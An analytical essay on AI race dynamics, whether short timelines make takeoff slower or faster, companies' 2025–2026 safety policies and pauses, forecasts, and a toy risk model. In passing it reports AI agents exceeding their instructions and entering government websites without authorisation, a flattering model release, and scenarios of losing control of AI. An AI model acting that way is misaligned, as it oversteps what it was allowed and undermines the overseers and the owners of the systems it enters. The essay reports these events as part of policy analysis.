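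Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that hides its progress for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Secrecy matters more now that companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. An independent evaluator who tracked those models would make secretly racing ahead less attractive.

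Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. Their result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't respond to one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down when a rival does. Firms that know who is ahead may gamble, but they can also reach an agreement if they can see whether a rival has kept its word.

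*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models trust more explicitly. It assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and knows the other is rational, both stop at a definite point, though usually later than a monopolist would. They may race until disaster is certain if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each suspects too strongly that the other will never stop.

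A slow takeoff should make it easier for firms to rely on each other's promises to stop. If confirming that a rival has stopped takes a month, the check uses up a third of a three-month takeoff but only about 1% of an eight-year one. Firms in a slow takeoff can take a small risk on each other's promises and check the result before they take a larger one.

Failing to cooperate could greatly increase the risk of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and calculates that a common rule for all companies would cut it to 5.8%. If the chance at full speed were 25%, the rule would cut it to 3.8%. In the 75% case, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much monthly hazard as the common rule would require. These figures depend on judgements about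 risk that nobody can check, and competition between companies explains only part of the difference between the racing and common-rule results.

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Executives have described the problem much as the economists have. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

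A month later, Anthropic dropped its most important promise to stop even if its competitors didn't. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, had committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It warns that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

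Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but longer studies gave unclear results, and stronger models were available by the time those studies ended. It also cited slow government action and protections that no company could provide alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The company put more weight on competition when it spoke to Business Insider. Firstpost quotes the company on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

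The policy still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will hold back a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all the relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. The promise to wait because it is ahead disappears once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, so it applies least in a close race. (Anthropic had published three further versions of the policy by the end of May.)

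In April 2025, OpenAI made its own standards partly dependent on competitors. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). One reason for concern is that if every company had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards everywhere, even if each company stayed a little more careful than the least careful one.

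OpenAI had also greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to reports mentioned by The Decoder, which described a new framework that combined automated tests with deeper reviews. Automated tests can save time without making a review worse, so shorter reviews don't by themselves show that the company was less careful. But during this period OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

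In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, having paused training of its most advanced models the week before. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that the pause followed cases in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. By November it was saying that its new requirements slowed its releases.

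InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that OpenAI called the pause costly and complained that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

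Capital spending adds to the pressure, because expensive chips lose value whether or not a company has a new model to run on them. This spending can also look hypocritical, because the leaders of AI companies ask for stronger regulation while investing billions of dollars in the technology they warn about. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company can sincerely want rules that slow everyone down and still prefer racing to falling behind if there are no such rules.

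### Pressure and harm

These events are good evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, since Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote competition into their policies. There is much less evidence that competition has made their models more dangerous. Anthropic said in February that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and others overtake them, had not yet happened. OpenAI's clause shows that it wanted the option to lower its requirements, but not that it has lowered them.

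The incidents that led OpenAI to pause also happened during training and testing, so an earlier release date didn't cause them. A company facing less competition might have trained such capable models more slowly or built better test environments first, but no one can test this by comparing what happened with a 2026 in which OpenAI had no rivals.

The pauses do show that race pressure has limits. A company can sometimes stop for a few weeks and remain a leader despite some losses. Stopping for a year would be much harder, and a slow takeoff could require many such decisions.

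### Could warning shots ease the pressure?

A slow takeoff leaves time for warning shots, which might lead to better governance and so reduce the pressure to rush. One commenter doubted that this would outweigh the added pressure from extra years of competition.

In 2026, warning shots quickly changed companies' behaviour. After the July incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. It restructured its research systems, stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training, and began monitoring all internal use of models with tools. By September, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had voiced support for Amodei's call to slow down.

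Governments have moved more slowly than AI has. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities alarmed cybersecurity experts, made the danger undeniable and policymakers more willing to act. He wants independent experts to test the most capable models and the government to be able to block unsafe ones, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. But he worries that the first official responses are at least a year behind the technology, and notes that Congress can take several years to act.

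The state laws are weak evidence for the warning-shot argument. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, before Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face incident, so those events can't have caused them. The laws mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these requirements stops a company from releasing a model because a rival is about to release one.

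Disclosure could still help indirectly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier when firms can see what their rivals are doing. A reporting rule also turns some private failures into public warning shots. If a law applies to every large developer, none of them loses customers by obeying it. In September, OpenAI asked for international standards partly to solve such collective-action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

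Countries have hardly begun to reach agreement on AI. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. China, in its account of the talks, called for AI to stay under human control. Such talks may lead to something, but so far they give an American company no reason to expect a Chinese one to slow down.

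A warning shot can also make the race worse. An AI that breaks into well-defended computer systems is frightening, but it also shows governments and investors how powerful such an AI is. Amodei took Mythos Preview as proof that AI models have become tools of national strategic importance. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that limited disasters won't deter anyone as long as the winner still takes everything.

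The commenter's doubt about governance looks reasonable on the evidence of 2026, but it is weaker as an argument for a fast takeoff. If laws take two or three years to pass, a warning shot in the first year of an eight-year takeoff could still lead to laws in time to affect most of it, while one in a six-month takeoff would come too late for any new law. A fast takeoff would end the competition sooner but give companies and governments almost no chance to restrain it.

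### Would more time bring more rivals?

Longer timelines give other companies and countries time to catch up by hiring researchers, building data centres and copying what the leaders have published. This is why some people in 2023 thought that hurrying would ease the pressure from China.

The argument is weaker now, because the American lead that the commenter put at several years in 2023 looks much shorter. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's lead over its closest rival at four to eight months, and expects the rival to need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. These are rough estimates by different people, but a rival that close is already competing. Bringing takeoff forward from 2028 to 2027 would reduce the pressure from China only if Chinese developers couldn't speed up too.

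The effect of a small lead depends on how long takeoff lasts. If the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If takeoff lasts eight years, their takeoffs overlap for seven and a half. This supports the commenter's view that a slow takeoff prolongs competition. It also shows why a fast takeoff is tempting to a country that thinks it is ahead and alarming to one that thinks it is behind.

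Where rivals are based matters, as well as how many there are. The US government could in principle put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under one law, but it can't do that to a company in China. With a Chinese rival, a pause would need an agreement between the two governments and some way to check that both were keeping it. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

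A foreign rival can increase the pressure to release unsafe models even when it is behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. It warns that in a closer race, similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. American AI companies can use the same argument to lobby against regulation, so competition with China can weaken the rules that would have eased competition among them.

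Longer timelines can add rivals, but companies may also fail or merge in that time, and governments may use it to negotiate. The policies of 2025 and 2026 mostly fit the commenter's greater worry about races between companies. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's commitments refer to other frontier developers in any country. A few extra years before takeoff might add a Chinese competitor or two, but several American companies were already close enough to race one another.

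## Do short timelines make takeoff slower or faster?

The safety case for hurrying depends on the claim that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Hadshar and Lintz, who tried to state OpenAI's case as strongly as they could, give two main reasons why an early takeoff would be slower. Companies may find it easier to agree on a careful pace while few of them are at the frontier. AI developers may also have less compute overhang now than later, meaning less unused computing power for a sudden jump.

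In their reconstruction, time during takeoff is worth more than time before it for regulation as well as safety research, because governments tend to regulate in response to events. Someone who accepts all this should be willing to give up some time before takeoff to get more time during it.

### How unused chips could cause a jump

In a takeoff model that Tom Davidson built for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, the effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

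effective compute = software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Software belongs in the formula because a better training method gets the same result with fewer chips. An overhang appears when computing power becomes cheaper or more plentiful but AI developers don't use it.

Suppose that better software doubles effective compute every year, and that the computing power available for one training run also doubles every year. Takeoff starts when effective compute reaches 16 times its 2027 level and ends at 256 times. The table compares a world without restrictions with one in which governments hold every training run to the computing power of 2027 and lift this cap in 2031. (To keep the example simple, AI doesn't speed up its own development.)

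| Year | Available computing power | Software | Effective compute, no cap | Effective compute, cap until 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2028 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2029 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 2030 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| 2031 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 |

Without the cap, takeoff runs from 2029 to 2031. With it, takeoff still hasn't started in 2030, and a single training run in 2031 takes AI through all of it. The cap makes the timeline two years longer and shortens takeoff from two years to the length of that run. Vastly superhuman AI arrives in 2031 either way, but with the cap, nobody can study or correct the systems in between. This is why Hadshar and Lintz think the leading company might make takeoff safer by using up any overhang, especially if doing so brings takeoff only slightly closer.

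The size of the jump depends on how long the cap lasts and what else happens during it. When a one-year cap ended, only twice as much computing power would be available as developers were using. If software also stopped improving under the four-year cap, effective compute would reach only 16 in 2031. Takeoff would start then and, at the old rate, end in 2033, taking as long as it would have without a cap. Chipmakers might also produce fewer chips once AI companies had less use for them.

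One reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post guessed that better algorithms matter about as much as better chips, so a pause would gain six months now but lose three months later. If that is right, a pause is worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than two present ones. One commenter on Conjecture's post thought safety work near the end was worth ten times as much as work now, and anyone who agrees should then oppose a pause.

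The example with the cap also relies on a fixed end date. If vastly superhuman AI is going to arrive in 2040 whatever anyone does, a takeoff that starts in 2030 lasts ten years and one that starts in 2039 lasts one. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* similarly points out that in the usual graphs, AI in a slow takeoff is more capable at every point than AI in a fast one, because it started improving earlier. But the end date isn't fixed in reality, and a company that brings the start of takeoff forward by a year may bring the end forward by two, making takeoff a year shorter.

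### Would building more chips help?

Altman's plans to expand chip production led to a long argument on LessWrong about what an overhang is. One commenter offered two thought experiments. If the next century's technical and economic progress all happened tonight, people would have extremely powerful AI tomorrow, after a takeoff of one day, so speeding up progress doesn't always slow takeoff. If everyone on Earth instead hibernated for 20 years and then resumed where they had stopped, takeoff would happen later but just as fast, so delay doesn't always make takeoff faster.

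On this view, the way to get the slowest takeoff is to speed up everything except the bottleneck that keeps AI from becoming dangerous. Anyone who thinks the bottleneck is the number of chips, as people who worry about compute overhang generally do, should want to build chips slowly.

Someone who worked on AI chips defended the expansion. This commenter argued that chips are dangerous when they pile up unused, but that if every new chip goes straight into an AI cluster, developers see what each increase in computing power does before they make the next. The chips are also specialised for today's kinds of network and might not run a radically different one well. The commenter contrasted this with a world in which investors ignore AI for 20 years while computing gets 256 times cheaper. Computing that costs $7 trillion now would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody would eventually buy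 it and try a very large training run.

This is a good answer to the worry about idle chips, but chips in use can speed up takeoff too. Suppose a company uses a fifth of its chips for research and the rest to serve customers. Once its AI can do research, the company can move all its chips to research and have five times as much computing power for it, without buying any more. The more chips the company owns by then, the more AI researchers it can run. Altman's expansion might therefore leave fewer chips unused and still make takeoff faster.

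An early takeoff also leaves more room to increase spending. If the largest training run costs $1 billion when takeoff starts, a company that suddenly looks like the most valuable in history could raise this a hundredfold, to $100 billion. If the largest run already costs $50 billion, raising it to $100 billion only doubles it. Data centres take time to build, so this matters more in a takeoff of several years than in one of three months. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a 2026 forum post (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), predicts that the growth of computing power will slow down a lot from about 2032. If so, a takeoff that starts in 2028 would have several years of rapid expansion ahead of it, while one that starts in 2035 would have much less.

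Companies may leave some potential gains unused even when they move fast. In August 2026, the forecaster Brendan Halstead mentioned a rumoured overhang in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) that might produce unusually fast progress that year.

Takeoff may not depend much on new chips. If AI researchers can keep finding much better algorithms using the chips they already have, the result is what forecasters call a software-only singularity, and using up spare chips beforehand won't prevent it. Hurrying would then shorten the time before takeoff without making takeoff slower.

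### What a company can choose

The reader who told Hadshar and Lintz that a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff proposed judging "company acceleration" by its effects in different possible worlds, and imagined two of them, with these chances of survival:

| | Company accelerates | Company doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology allows a fast takeoff, and alignment is hard** | 0% | 1% |
| **Overhangs matter a lot, and alignment is merely tricky** | 50% | 5% |

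If both worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the average chance of survival from 3% to 25%. With these numbers, acceleration is still the better choice if there is only a 3% chance that we live in the world with overhangs.

Acceleration comes out well ahead because the reader sees almost no hope of survival in the other world. If going slower there raised the chance of survival by 20 percentage points instead of one, acceleration would be better only if the world with overhangs had a probability above about 31%. People who think extra years of alignment research could help them survive a fast takeoff can therefore believe in compute overhang and still want to wait.

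Governments may be able to control the length of takeoff more directly. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. An agreement that limited chip production as well as training runs would avoid much of the overhang. Another reader of Hadshar and Lintz's post thought that hardware might be easier to restrain than software, because chips depend on a fragile supply chain that runs through several countries. If governments can slow takeoff itself, nobody has to accept shorter timelines to make it slower.

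### Why later takeoffs may be slower

Unlike Altman, Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if timelines are longer, partly because of the order in which AI will probably automate different kinds of work. Better software, better chip designs and greater chip production can each create a feedback loop in which better AI produces still better AI.

The loops run at very different speeds. An AI that finds a better training method can try it on existing chips, perhaps within days. A better chip design is useful only after a factory has made the chips, and more production may require new factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster loops earlier. If automated software research is enough to start a takeoff, takeoff comes early and moves quickly. Otherwise, it starts only once AI can design chips or run factories, and its speed is limited by how fast industry can make chips and build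 factories.

Forethought's other reason is that AI may be hard to improve, which would lengthen both periods. But a company that waits doesn't make AI harder to improve, and it doesn't change the order of the loops.

Suppose AI is either easy to improve, in which case takeoff starts in two years and lasts six months, or hard to improve, in which case takeoff starts in 15 years and lasts six years. In this example, longer timelines go with slower takeoffs. But if AI is easy to improve and every company waits for two years, takeoff starts in four years and still lasts six months, or could be even shorter if chips accumulate during the wait. Evidence that timelines are long therefore suggests a slower takeoff, but deliberately delaying AI may leave takeoff speed unchanged or increase it.

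Altman and Forethought can therefore both be right. A delay could create an overhang, as Altman feared, even if late takeoffs are usually slower for other reasons. For a company deciding whether to hurry, only the effect of its own delay matters.

### What the AI Futures Project's model adds

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a model that treats timelines and takeoff together. It follows AI through several milestones:

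- An automated coder can do all of an AI company's coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of its research, which makes the human researchers obsolete.
- A superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task.

Takeoff starts somewhere between the automated coder and the superhuman researcher.

After AI has automated coding, how fast it improves depends heavily on what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste helps AI find improvements, but improvements also become harder to find. The balance between the two determines whether each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research takes less or more time than the last.

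Let *b* be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take

6 × (1 − b¹⁰)/(1 − b) months

That is about 19 months if *b* = 0.7 and about 13 years if *b* = 1.2. The forecasters' median estimate of *b* was 1.2, assuming only research taste improves. But *b* was below 1 in 38% of their simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The project's earlier *AI 2027* scenario was based on a value of roughly 0.7. Real takeoffs would be faster, because companies would also be adding chips and improving their coding.

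Shorter timelines went with faster takeoffs in the model. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a *b* below the *AI 2027* value, about twice the usual share. One cause is that some settings make automation more powerful both before and after AI can do all the coding. The forecasters also linked how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at research taste, so part of the correlation comes from an assumption, though a reasonable one. The correlation doesn't show what would have happened if a company in a simulation with an early takeoff had waited.

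Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wasn't sure the correlation was right. Part of him thought that a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have piled up by then. He also expected the first methods that worked to waste computing power, which would leave AI many easy improvements to make. This is close to Altman's argument, but it doesn't require anyone to leave chips idle, because a method that nobody discovers until 2040 would run on all the chips built for other AI systems before then.

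### How the forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed several times in less than two years. The dates in the table are medians unless it says otherwise.

| Forecast from | Timeline | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher in July 2027 | Nine months from there to superintelligence |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in mid-2032 (Eli Lifland) | From automated coder to superintelligence, a 30% chance of under one year and 60% of under three (Lifland) |
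| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) | Somewhat slower than in the earlier version of the model |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Superintelligence around the end of 2027, if there is a software-only singularity |

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the source of the April 2025 figures, estimated that humans without AI's help would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human, and another 95 to reach superintelligence. But AI would multiply the pace of research by 25 at the start, 250 partway through and 2,000 at the end, so both steps together would take nine months. The forecasters were very unsure, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

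Their December 2025 model forecast later dates than before for both coding automation and superintelligence, but still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. Lifland then forecast a faster takeoff than the model did, mainly because the model left out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

Timelines shortened again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after coding agents improved faster than expected. By August, his median had moved to November 2027.

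Takeoff didn't get faster in step with this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the same update, Halstead made two further adjustments of his own. He thought AI's help with hardware would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, and he set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unforeseen delays. These changes narrow the range, so takeoffs of a few weeks or a decade both look less likely.

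The forecast changed much more in November, after the research group METR studied Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

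All the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. In a toy model by Davidson, one of the simpler methods they consulted, superintelligence arrives in about a year if there is a software-only singularity. A company that developed a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2027 would then have only months before superintelligence.

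In the AI Futures Project's less extreme worked example, which Gan used to calculate risk, a takeoff at full speed takes eighteen months. That is still much closer to a fast takeoff than to the many years people often imagine when they hear "slow".

The same evidence can lead forecasters to expect both a shorter timeline and a faster takeoff. If AI already makes research much faster, it will probably take over research sooner and improve faster afterwards. The November forecasts therefore fit the correlation that Forethought described. They make Altman's preferred combination, a short timeline with a slow takeoff, look less likely than it did a year earlier. They don't show what would happen to takeoff if a company waited.

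### How strong is the evidence for a fast takeoff?

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence behind the November update. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed key data from the published report, saying it could help competitors. METR itself thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace was plausible. At the low end of that range, there is much less reason to expect takeoff in 2027.

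METR measured the pace using well-specified tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests make AI look much more capable than it is at real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research task that its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. If messy work holds AI back, both the timeline and takeoff could be longer than in the November forecasts. But AI might still speed up research a lot by doing the well-specified parts, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did.

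Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo later that month on a podcast. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil said they disagreed mostly about a software-only singularity, in which perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. He put the chance of one in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil didn't say how long takeoff would last without such a singularity. His doubts about the software loop imply a later start and, if Forethought is right about the slower loops, a slower takeoff.

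Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* falls between the extremes. It gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be alarming, but developers would have more chance to react than in the scenario Erdil describes.

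A smooth takeoff can also be fast. In 2023, Davidson forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. Astral Codex Ten compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slopes are gradual and continuous but still deadly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who once wrote a well-known argument for slow takeoff, now thinks that without any slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

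*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* is the clearest recent forecast of Altman's combination. It predicts AGI between 2028 and 2032, but a takeoff that could last until about 2050, because the first systems would learn slowly and have to wait for industry to build far more computing power. In this forecast, somebody could also invent a better way for AI to learn at any time, and the new AI would then spread quickly across all the existing chips. Takeoff is slow here because of how the first systems learn, so an AI company wouldn't make it any slower by hurrying to build them.

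## Why do people who accept the same causes reach opposite conclusions?

Altman (2023), in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and the commenter on *Are short timelines actually bad?* agreed that hurrying makes a slow takeoff more likely and that a slow takeoff gives developers time to fix faults, but they chose opposite corners of the table. Both could be reasoning correctly, because they may disagree about how large each effect is. A small model shows which of these sizes matter. Its numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any real risk.

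### One formula, two people

Let T be the number of years before takeoff and D the number of years takeoff lasts. The cumulative hazard is

H = H₀·exp(−aT − bD) + cD

and the probability of a catastrophic accident is 1 − exp(−H).

The H₀ term is the hazard from the unsolved technical problem. It starts at 1.5, which would mean a 78% chance of catastrophe with no safety work and no race. Each year of safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining hazard, set by a before takeoff and b during it. The other term is race pressure, which adds c for each year of takeoff.

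Two imaginary people, Ruth and Karl, both accept this formula. They agree about H₀ and disagree about everything else:

| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| **a, value of a year of safety work before takeoff** | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| **b, value of a year of safety work during takeoff** | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **c, hazard from a year of race pressure** | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Ruth thinks a year of work removes about 3% of the remaining technical hazard if it comes before takeoff and about 39% if it comes during takeoff. Karl's figures are 11% and 10%, so he sees little difference between the two. His estimate of the danger that racing adds in each year of takeoff is also five times Ruth's.

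Suppose a short timeline is 3 years and a long one 15, and that a fast takeoff lasts six months and a slow one four years. For a short timeline and a slow takeoff, Ruth's hazard is 1.5 × exp(−0.09 − 2) + 0.2, or about 0.39, which gives a 32% risk. These are all the results:

| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline, fast takeoff** | 66% | 67% |
| **Short timeline, slow takeoff** | 32% | 82% |
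| **Long timeline, fast takeoff** | 54% | 30% |
| **Long timeline, slow takeoff** | 28% | 69% |

Ruth and Karl almost exactly agree about how dangerous a short timeline with a fast takeoff would be, so they would seem to share a view of AI risk if asked only about that path. But Ruth thinks slowing takeoff would avoid most of the danger, while Karl thinks delaying its start would.

### When a slower takeoff helps

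Making takeoff slightly longer reduces the technical hazard and adds race pressure. The rate of change of H with D is

−b·H₀·exp(−aT − bD) + c

so a slightly slower takeoff makes an accident less likely if

b·H₀·exp(−aT − bD) > c

For Ruth, with a short timeline and a six-month takeoff, the left side (the technical hazard that further delay removes) is 0.53 and the right side (the race pressure it adds) is 0.05, so she should want takeoff to be slower. But the left side shrinks as takeoff gets longer, because fewer faults remain to fix. After about 5.2 years, it is smaller than the right side. With a long timeline, researchers have already done more of the work, and the best takeoff length for Ruth falls to about 4.5 years.

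Karl's left side is at most 0.15, even if takeoff starts today, and his right side is 0.25, so he should want the fastest possible takeoff on any timeline.

On a short timeline, Ruth can't make Karl prefer a four-year takeoff to a six-month one by showing him how quickly developers fix faults in systems that people are using. The extra three and a half years of racing add 0.875 to his hazard, and the extra safety work removes at most about 0.68, whatever the value of b. (If b is very large, six months is already enough to fix most faults.) To prefer the slower takeoff, he would have to change his mind about race pressure, lowering c to about 0.08. If Ruth instead adopted Karl's view of race pressure and kept her other beliefs, she would put the risk on a short timeline at 69% for a slow takeoff and 70% for a fast one.

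### How the link changes the choice

If timelines had no effect on takeoff speed, Ruth and Karl would both choose to wait, since both think a long timeline is safer at any takeoff speed.

If Altman is right that short timelines bring slow takeoffs and long timelines bring fast ones, Ruth and Karl can choose between only two of the four combinations. Ruth then prefers a short timeline, with a risk of 32% against 54%, while Karl prefers a long one, with a risk of 30% against 82%. If the link runs the other way, as Forethought expects, they choose between a short timeline with a fast takeoff and a long timeline with a slow one. Ruth now prefers the long timeline, at 28% against 66%. Karl has almost no preference, at 69% against 67%, because waiting allows more years of research but also brings the years of racing he fears.

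Hurrying doesn't have to guarantee a slow takeoff to persuade Ruth, but it has to make one much more likely. If waiting leaves a 30% chance of a slow takeoff, hurrying has to raise that chance to about 60% before she prefers it.

Her preference for hurrying is also fragile in another way. Suppose Altman's link holds perfectly and Ruth adopts just one of Karl's numbers:

| What Ruth adopts from Karl | Short timeline, slow takeoff | Long timeline, fast takeoff |
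|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 32% | 54% |
| **Early safety work is worth more (a = 0.12)** | 29% | 20% |
| **Safety work during takeoff is worth less (b = 0.1)** | 67% | 61% |
| **Race pressure is worse (c = 0.25)** | 69% | 58% |

Any one of the changes is enough to make Ruth want to wait. Karl still prefers the long timeline if he adopts any one or two of Ruth's numbers. With these dates, someone who wants to hurry has to accept the link and believe that early work is worth little, that later work is worth a lot and that racing is a minor danger. Someone who wants to wait can be wrong about two of those last three and still be right to wait.

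### What the formula leaves out

The model treats time before takeoff and time during takeoff as substitutes, so more of one makes the other less useful. But early research could make later research more productive. If researchers spend the years before takeoff building detectors that still work on stronger systems, they will learn more from each year of takeoff, and b will rise.

Race pressure probably varies too. Companies might race harder in a fast takeoff, when a small lead could be decisive. On a short timeline, Karl would still prefer the fast takeoff unless its yearly hazard from racing reached about 1.4, more than five times the figure he uses for a slow one. In a slow takeoff, warning shots might lead to laws that lower c over time. Competition could also make companies skip safety work, which would lower b as well as raise c.

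The formula leaves out sudden jumps in ability, so it gives a jumpy takeoff the same credit as a smooth one of equal length. It also assumes that half-finished alignment research removes about half the danger, whereas the 25-year project in Soares's example removes none until it is complete.

People may also want a slow takeoff for reasons unrelated to accidents. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other problems that would arrive quickly, such as what rights digital beings should have and who gets the resources of outer space. Institutions normally settle such questions through long deliberation and trial and error, and a fast takeoff would leave no time for either.

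### Where real people stand

Nobody in the dispute has published values for a, b and c, but their texts show which effects they stress. Soares responded to Altman directly. Altman had sent him a draft of the essay, and Soares (2023), in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, printed his notes on it beside the final wording. Yudkowsky and Soares later put their case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The letters in this table are an interpretation of what each of them wrote:

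| | What they stress | What they favour |
|---|---|---|
| **Altman** | Learning from systems in use (high b), and a link from short timelines to slow takeoff | Short timeline, slow takeoff |
| **LessWrong commenter** | The unsolved technical problem (high a) and race pressure (high c) | Long timeline, fast takeoff |
| **Soares** | Alignment work that doesn't need stronger systems (high a), and doubt that releasing weak ones helps much (low b) | More time before takeoff |
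| **Yudkowsky and Soares** | A danger that practice on weaker systems can't remove | A worldwide halt |

Altman's view is close to Ruth's. He wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which is a reason to think that years without such models add little to safety work. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the things that could make OpenAI change its plans, but he thought companies could contain race pressure. He cited OpenAI's cap on shareholders' returns and its promise to help other developers in the late stages instead of racing them, and he suggested that the most advanced developers might agree to limit how fast they increased computing power.

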